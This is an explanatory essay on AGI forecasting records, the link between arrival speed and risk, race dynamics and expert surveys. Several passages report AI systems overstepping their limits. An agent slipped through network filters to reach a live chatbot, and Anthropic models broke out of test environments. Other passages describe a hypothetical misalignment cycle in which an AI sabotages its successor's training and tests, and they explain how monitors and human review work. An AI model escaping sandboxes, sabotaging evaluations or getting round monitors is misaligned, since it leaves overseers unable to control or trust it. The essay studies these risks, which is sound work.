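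The measures behind the combined figure varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, the story predicted that AI would improve from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best real system reached 74.5. The estimated speedup of AI research was also well behind the story, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much AI helped researchers in early 2025.

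Some grades depend on which version of a prediction is used. The group's original graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve from the same model predicted. The mean also depends on the averaging method. It was about 65 per cent when averaged by category, but is 75 per cent when every prediction counts equally.

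Few forecasters publish predictions specific enough to grade. Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 held up, including unreliable personal assistants and much more successful coding agents. Its description of mid-2026 was less accurate, since China had not merged its leading AI projects into one national effort.

### The older record

Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In 2023, the best AI systems were still far below top experts in most fields. He expected the event itself between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not happen before 2005, and 2030 has not arrived, but a 25-year window is not a very demanding test.

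Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, so his date is not due yet either. His other forecasts are less impressive. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, recalls a review from 2022 in which he found that futurists, Kurzweil included, were generally wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning. (Luu is no kinder to the sceptic in his title, who called Meta a dying company in November 2024. Its revenue grew by 22 per cent the next year.)

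The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the computing power of the brain have done surprisingly well. Besides Kurzweil's, it cites one by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and since 2001 has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. But people remember forecasts that now look good more easily than ones that failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same method to predict that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040.

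Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to avoid this in a more systematic study, *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, by collecting 95 predictions of all kinds. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Experts contradicted one another, and the study's authors concluded that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Sceptics could use this result to dismiss any expert who named a date.

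Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the result of the comparison between experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet error. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed that a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant had produced the false conclusion. Grace could find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. The correction removes the evidence that expertise made no difference, but it doesn't show that the experts forecast well.

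Collections like this one also over-represent people who like making public predictions. The database counts a 1970s survey of computer scientists as a single entry, though about ten times as many people answered it as made well-known public predictions before 1980. Most of those scientists were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 book. Armstrong's summary is that experts are generally overconfident and that models are better than expert judgement. The AI Futures Project's experience supports the first lesson better than the second, since its forecasters' intuitions have sometimes done better than their models.

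A model can also fail because one number is wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. In a review quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and they improved by about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms become almost 4 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

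### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, scored the forecasts of the last 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who took their "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

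Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous open problem, like those with a Millennium Prize, by the end of 2027. The median AI researcher in a large 2024 survey expected this to happen in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI reported an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow.

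He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly expected it to fall back partway to the old trend. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as a small step, but on a hard test that rise can take about as much progress as one from 10 to 20 per cent.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete half of all software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. At the time, the best system managed tasks of about 5 hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The measurement was very rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

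Not all the evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose participants predicted test scores for the end of 2025. Their median for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were 20 points too low on a hacking test but, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters seem to have been fairly good at predicting a few months ahead in 2025, and much worse at anticipating 2026.

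The superforecasters' poor showing is also specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, but the tournament also dealt with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. General forecasting skill may help less when a field is changing faster than it did in the past, because forecasters usually rely on history.

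Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Todd finds that he and most others were right to expect no large change in employment or economic output by now. But AI revenue grew faster than nearly everyone had predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

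### What a good record is worth

A forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 and one who expects decades of steady exponential progress could have made the same predictions about test scores and revenue in 2025. If those predictions came true, they would be evidence against a forecaster who had expected AI to stall, but they wouldn't favor either of the first two over the other. Similarly, world population kept matching von Foerster's curve for years after the feedback the curve assumed had failed.

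The later part of *AI 2027* depends on claims that its 2025 predictions did not test. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that if computing power stayed fixed while algorithms improved ten times as fast, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast. That assumption could be false even if every test score predicted in the scenario had been exactly right.

People who have predicted AI's coding ability well deserve some trust about when AC will arrive, because AC is fairly close to what AI can do now. They deserve less trust about SAR, and less still about TED-AI, because each requires the trend to continue further and into less familiar work. Todd's rule for interpreting company leaders has the same limit. It comes from 18 months in which people still did most of the research, and the same correction may not work afterwards.

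Predictions about how much AI speeds up AI research are much more informative, because the two imaginary forecasters would disagree about them, but the record is very short. The group judged the speedup to be behind schedule in February 2026 and five months ahead in November. Some of that change was probably real, but some came from revised estimates of the speedup, which companies still measure largely by asking their staff.

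The November forecast may also turn out to be impossible to grade, because since August the group has been predicting what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible. If companies or governments slow development in 2027 and SAR does not arrive, forecasters will still be able to argue about whether it would have arrived without the slowdown.

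## Whether an earlier or faster arrival makes AGI more dangerous

To connect the date of AGI with the danger, a forecaster has to judge how dangerous each possible future would be and then weigh those futures by how likely they are:

total risk = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × chance of catastrophe in it)

The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. Here is an example with three imaginary people and invented numbers:

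| | Chance of an intelligence explosion | Risk with an explosion | Risk without one | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 70% | 40% | 5% | 29.5% |
| Bob | 5% | 40% | 5% | 6.75% |
| Carol | Any figure | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Alice's total is 0.70 × 40 + 0.30 × 5 = 29.5 per cent, and Bob's is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 5 = 6.75 per cent. They agree about how dangerous AI would be with an explosion and without one. Alice's total is more than four times as high only because she thinks an explosion is more likely. If new evidence persuaded Bob to accept her probability of an explosion, he would have to raise his total to 29.5 per cent too, even though he had learned nothing about alignment.

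Carol's estimate of the total risk from AGI would stay at 20 per cent whether or not she expected an intelligence explosion. For example, she might fear gradual disempowerment and think it just as likely whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

With two scenarios, the formula can also be written as

total risk = risk without an explosion + chance of an explosion × (risk with one − risk without one)

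The two forecasts are linked only through the difference in the brackets. For Alice and Bob it is 35 percentage points, so each extra 10 points on the chance of an explosion adds 3.5 points to their total. It is zero for Carol, and it could be negative for someone who trusted today's leading AI companies more than whoever would be ahead after decades of slow progress. The strength of the link therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that speed adds to the danger.

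### Early and fast are different

An early arrival leaves less time to prepare for AGI, while a fast takeoff leaves less time between AGI and superintelligence. If AGI arrived in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later, people would have about two years to prepare for AGI and then a decade to study human-level systems. If AGI arrived in 2045 and superintelligence followed within months, people would have almost twenty years to prepare, but they would have to do nearly all their testing on systems weaker than AGI.

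A later arrival helps most with work that mainly takes time, such as passing laws or building vaccine factories, while a slower takeoff helps most with work that requires the dangerous system or something close to it. Alignment needs both kinds of work. Someone who says that AGI in 2028 would be a disaster may be worried about the date, the takeoff or both, and these worries call for different remedies. Delaying AGI from 2028 to 2035 would do little to address a fear that is only about the six months after it arrives.

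### Less time to adapt

Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion could raise the risks of AI. One is that capabilities would grow faster than society could adapt. An explosion would bring biological attacks, cyberattacks, upheaval in the job market and loss of control sooner, but it would not speed up every defence by the same amount.

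AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. Attack and defence are better matched in computer security because both are mostly digital, though a company may still take weeks to approve a fix before installing it. The order of inventions also matters, because a model that can help design a pathogen is much more dangerous if it arrives before the safeguards against misuse.

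This danger comes from early arrival as well as from fast takeoff. If a country needs five years to build vaccine factories, and AI that can design pathogens is two years away, the country will be unprepared even if AI progress never accelerates.

Ord adds a problem specific to fast takeoff. If each new model is a much larger jump than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such chance from that year. A model trained to work on its own for long periods failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

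Repairs like these take time. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. At that pace, a company that needed a month to understand a failure would be studying a model two doublings out of date by the end of the month.

### Weaker oversight

Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose opportunities to notice problems and eventually the expertise to fix them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how far companies have handed AI research over to AI. It divides the handoff into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what work to do. AI already does most of the work, but people still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model.

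Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all records. This isn't necessarily careless, because the monitors pick out the worst cases and no company could hire enough people to read the rest. But human oversight now depends on whether the AI monitors flag the right records.

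Speed increases the pressure to remove people from the work altogether. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would take a fifth as long. If the AI's part of the work became ten times as fast and the people did not speed up, waiting would take up about 98 per cent of each session. A company in a hurry would be strongly tempted to let AI give the approvals.

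The worst outcome is what Pistillo and colleagues call a misalignment cycle. A misaligned AI working inside the company could tamper with its successor's training data, or sabotage the tests that would expose the successor's faults. Each generation could then inherit the wrong aims while becoming more capable. Ord also warns that one unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all later ones. Agent-4 tries to do this in *AI 2027*.

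Nobody has seen a full cycle of this kind. One necessary condition is that developers fail to recognise a misaligned model, and there is evidence that this can happen. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish normal models from some that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also say that the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because companies are handing over the work anyway. Some of the danger therefore belongs in the "without an explosion" column of the table. An explosion would make it worse by fitting more generations of models, and more unsupervised decisions, into the time people take to discover that something is wrong.

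### Fewer checks on power

The remaining danger is that some people could use AGI to gain power over others. Governments, companies and courts restrain one another only as long as none of them can vastly out-think the rest. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would end this balance. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one. A small group with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key officials one by one. Later, a government that had automated its main functions would need far fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

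Like Kokotajlo, Ord thinks that faster progress would make a lead count for more, and so make it more likely that the winner takes everything. People are usually reassured by how quickly AI spreads. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small today, but if progress were ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the present pace.

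The risk of one company or country getting far ahead depends much more on the speed of takeoff than on its date, since a sudden takeoff in 2060 could still create such a lead.

Chan and colleagues say that all three effects are uncertain. AI may become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give society more time. Even a general superintelligence might have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and permits. Some new abilities could also favour defenders and make the world more stable. These are reasons to lower the 40 per cent risk that Alice and Bob share. But the risk remains higher than it would be without an intelligence explosion unless these delays hold back dangerous uses of AI as much as useful ones, and the comparison of viruses with vaccines suggests that they often won't.

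### Whether safety research would speed up too

AI that can do AI research can presumably do safety research as well. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) proposed using AI first to help people check the work of more complex models, and later to develop better alignment methods. It argued that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, since the company had done its best safety work with its most capable models. It also said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to rise.

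The important measure is how fast safety research advances relative to capability research. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast for a year. If safety research also becomes ten times as fast, both make ten years' progress, and safety researchers are no further behind than they would have been after ten ordinary years. If safety research becomes only four times as fast, it falls six years behind. In either case, parliaments have only one year to respond.

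Some evidence suggests that the offset is real. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. They also cite an experiment in which AI helped people find common ground, so AI might also speed up some of society's decisions. Companies can devote more of their AI labour to safety, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage this with tax incentives, prizes or access to computing power.

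A company can use a misaligned AI to improve its products and find out fairly quickly whether they work, but it can't rely on the same AI to tell it whether the next model is safe. Pistillo and colleagues point out that such an AI could approve safety experiments that waste resources, and few people would notice. AI helps most with safety problems that have a clear test of success, and the tests for misalignment are among the things that most need improving. AI's help with safety research is therefore a good reason to doubt that danger rises in step with speed, but it gives little reason to expect that help to cancel out the added danger of speed, especially if the misalignment begins before people have handed the safety work to AI.

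### Whether an early start makes takeoff slower

Altman also held, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. He thought the best combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. If AGI came soon, he expected AI companies to find it easier to cooperate, and a slow takeoff to be more likely because there would be less spare computing power for a sudden jump.

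The argument about spare computing power is that AI could leap ahead suddenly after a long pause in research. If AI research stopped for ten years while chip makers carried on, whoever then found the missing idea for AGI could immediately run it on far more computing power than exists today. If developers instead use new chips as they appear, AI improves along with the hardware, without a large jump.

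AI companies have built many data centres since 2023. According to Chan and colleagues, they are investing a larger share of American output than went to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This construction has affected Altman's argument in several ways.

The spare computing power is now very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run millions of AI researchers if expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's models. Most of that capacity now serves customers, but the company could redirect it. An intelligence explosion would therefore have a huge workforce even if it began this year.

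Better software adds to the surplus. The price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of this drop came from cheaper hardware, but much of it came from better software. Hardware that could run one expert-level system when the system was invented might run many of them a year later.

Altman's argument also overlooks how early AI development affects the supply of chips. Investors paid for the data centres largely because the early models were so useful, so starting early helped to create the computing power it was supposed to precede. Altman later tried to raise money for making AI chips, which critics found hard to reconcile with a worry about having too many.

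Part of the argument still holds. Companies already spend so much that they have less room to multiply their spending suddenly. And because they used their chips as they got them, people have seen a long series of intermediate models and had some chance to learn from each.

Even if an early start does slow takeoff, the benefit has to outweigh the preparation that people lose. Here is another invented example:

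| | Risk if takeoff is fast | Risk if takeoff is slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early AGI | 45% | 15% |
| Late AGI | 30% | 5% |

If late AGI has a 70 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, its total risk is 22.5 per cent. If an early start cuts that chance to 40 per cent, the total risk of early AGI is still higher, at 27 per cent. The early start is safer only if it cuts the chance below 25 per cent. Other numbers would give other answers, but the build-out makes a reduction that large hard to believe.

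The argument is more convincing as a warning about how to delay AI. If governments stopped AI research for ten years but let computing power double every year, developers would restart with about a thousand times as much computing power as when they stopped. A long pause would be much safer if it also limited the number of chips.

### When danger changes the date

The date and speed of AGI's arrival affect how dangerous it is, but beliefs about the danger can also affect when and how fast it arrives, because people who think AI is dangerous can slow its development.

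In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed its own model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to better-isolated computers.

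Running the new safeguards also takes computing power and can interrupt work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and all use of them with tools. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according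 to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

The monitoring worked fairly well this time. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, as the newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But according to the same article, the model's training already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI decided to abandon the run and start a new one with more alignment measures.

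Anthropic reacted differently at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, and that neither company was actually stopping. 北京商报 reports that by late September, after its own models had broken out of their test environments, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Amodei had publicly called for a moderate slowdown, and Altman had supported him.

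OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, and the first covered only part of its work. This delay is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any AGI forecast. The pauses show that a leading company will accept some delay when it has concrete evidence of danger, but not that it would do so during an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times as fast, a 25-day pause would give up about eight months of progress at today's rate, and a company with a close rival would find that much harder to accept.

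### A limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all the leading companies slow down together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, asks for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would apply the limits even to well-behaved AI because, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

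Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested basing such a limit on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called the loss. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI. His example is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

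Davidmanheim objects that companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one company cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.52, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. This problem arises in practice, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters would solve it, but the companies would still have to test their models on the same text.

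Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but pointed out that each company measures its loss on its own private code. He also argued that the loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference comes from later training, which the loss does not measure. Kaplan warned that if companies limited only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Christiano's fear of AI that learns to chase high scores is about this kind of training.

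In a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, since a limit may not hold companies back if they can raise it whenever they judge their own safeguards adequate. Kaplan suggests having outside evaluators work inside the companies, which would make the limit more credible. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider similar measures, including a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. But they warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

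A limit that worked would change how the arrival date relates to the danger, because companies could not pass it until monitoring had improved enough. Superintelligence would then arrive later if safety turned out to be hard and sooner if easy. Without a limit, it could arrive on the same date in either case, and would be more dangerous if safety were hard.

### AI 2040: ten years by agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a scenario with a much longer delay, in which an international agreement moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

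How much a ten-year delay would reduce the risk from AGI depends on how people use the time. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, a 40 per cent risk would fall to about 14 per cent. If it removed only 1 per cent a year, the risk would still be about 36 per cent, a small reduction compared with the lives that earlier medical progress could have saved.

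The agreement would also have to hold. Each year, its member countries would know more about AI and be better able to break the agreement, and they would gain more by breaking it if chips kept accumulating. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways of checking compliance before they need them. They also suggest that countries make clear in advance whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated AI research.

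The plan also helps readers interpret forecasts. The same organisation has published one scenario in which superintelligence arrives before 2030 and another in which it arrives in 2040. The two are compatible because they assume different policies. A reader who considered 2030 and 2040 equally likely might report the average, 2035, although superintelligence doesn't arrive that year in either scenario.

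### How fear of a rival brings the date forward

Fear of AI does not always slow its development. Fisher and Severini extend Vinge's argument about competition. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Competitors who expect AGI all want to build it first, and their race brings it about.

The most important belief is that a small lead will become permanent. Pistillo and colleagues quote AI companies' expectation that an early advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. A company that expects an intelligence explosion may think second place is worth nothing, whereas in an ordinary industry the second company to market can still do well.

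An example with invented numbers shows how a company could sincerely fear AI and still hurry. Suppose it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if it and its only rival both wait, 30 per cent if it races, and 40 per cent if it waits while its less careful rival races. Suppose also that it would win if it raced. Let w be the chance that the rival would wait too. The risk from waiting is then

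10w + 40(1 − w) = 40 − 30w

This is below 30 per cent only if w is above one third. If the company trusts its rival less than that, it will race, and will believe it is making the world safer. If it puts the risk from the rival at 70 per cent instead of 40, it will wait only if w is above two thirds, so greater fear of the rival's AI makes the company more likely to race.

Two rival companies may both race to build AGI, even though both would prefer that neither did, because neither can be sure that the other will wait. Reliable inspections could stop this by giving each company good reason to think that the other is waiting. A public warning only about how dangerous AI is might not help, because each company may decide that the danger lies mainly in the other's AI.

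Pachocki gave a mild version of this reasoning when OpenAI announced its August pause. He described a feeling of urgency and the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A company can use that concern to justify better safeguards or a faster schedule.

Governments could react more violently. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. This could happen even if superintelligence is never built, as long as a government believes it is coming soon and can't tell how far the rival has got. A confident but mistaken forecast of an imminent intelligence explosion could therefore cause a war.

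### What a date has to assume

An AGI forecast can predict either when AGI would arrive if nobody tried to slow it down, or when it will arrive given what companies and governments are likely to do. The November forecast from the AI Futures Project is the first kind, but people often quote such dates as if they were the second.

A forecast that assumes no restrictions can differ greatly from one that allows for them. Suppose a forecaster gives the SAR milestone a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without restrictions and a 10 per cent chance with them, and thinks restrictions have a 30 per cent chance of being in force. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10, or 45 per cent. Two people who give 60 and 45 per cent may therefore agree on every technical question and differ only because the second allows for restrictions.

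The same applies to estimates of catastrophe. If Alice's 29.5 per cent assumes that governments do nothing, her warnings may help make it outdated. If they led to rules that cut the chance of an explosion from 70 to 40 per cent, her estimate would fall to 19 per cent. If they set off a race that raised the chance to 90 per cent, it would rise to 36.5 per cent. Her view of the technology would be the same in both cases, so comparing her estimate with someone else's requires knowing which policies each of them assumed.

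## Whether people who expect AGI sooner also expect more harm

Groups of experts who expect AGI early often put the risk of catastrophe higher than other groups do, though many of them also expect larger benefits. It is less clear whether this holds for individuals, because there seems to be no published analysis that compares when each respondent expects AGI with their estimate of the risk.

For over fifty years, pollsters have asked both when AGI will arrive and how much harm it might do. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from about 1972. Of those who answered a question on whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

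### Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013

In polls in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming science continued without major disruption. They then asked respondents to suppose that such AI existed and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

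| Group | Replies (response rate) | Median date for even odds | Superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Extremely good (mean) | Extremely bad (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 28% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 20% | 8% |
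| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 31% | 6% |

The group that expected human-level AI soonest also gave the highest risk estimate. But dates can't explain most of the differences in risk estimates, since the theorists expected human-level AI only two years before the most-cited researchers did, yet put the chance of an existential catastrophe more than twice as high.

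Both of the more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and they were much more willing to reply. People from the AGI conferences gave 42 per cent of all the answers. Without those answers, the average for "extremely bad" would fall from 18 per cent to about 12.

Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to tell.

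### When the date moved and the risk did not

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered the 2023 survey, 15 per cent of those reached. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). In both surveys, the milestone was AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers.

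| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year with a 50% chance of the milestone | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction (mean) | 14% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power (mean) | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI (mean) | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Explosive technological progress within two years of the milestone (median) | 20% | 20% |

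The predicted date moved 13 years closer in a single year, but the risk estimates either barely changed or fell. If these researchers had thought an early arrival was dangerous in itself, we would expect those estimates to have risen. But other things changed too. For example, public concern about AI suddenly grew, which might have reassured some of them. Only about 150 people answered each of the extinction questions in 2022, so the survey could also have missed a rise of two or three percentage points.

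Belief in an intelligence explosion did not change either. Survey respondents read an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years, and rated how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer was 41 to 60 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29 per cent of respondents in 2016 thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 per cent gave it about even odds, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

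Researchers' belief in an intelligence explosion and their estimates of the risk have both stayed steady. We would expect this if they feared a fast takeoff rather than an early one, but also if they had not thought much about how their answers fit together, and there are signs that they had not. In the 2023 survey, the date for automating every task was 2047, but the date for automating every occupation was 2116. The median probability given for extinction through loss of control was 10 per cent, twice the median for extinction through AI advances of any kind, although the second includes the first.

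In one comparison from the 2023 survey, the group that expected the milestone sooner also expected more harm. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others did. Their median probability for extinction was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who studied in Europe or North America. They also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome, at 15 per cent compared with 10 per cent for those who studied in North America.

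People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the question may have made people worried, or that people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt, in April and May 2023, to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried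 participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| By 2100, AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
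| Severe harm from AI to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition leaves out the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people lose influence but still live comfortably.

Neither group changed its estimates much, and many of the participants who did change theirs had reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

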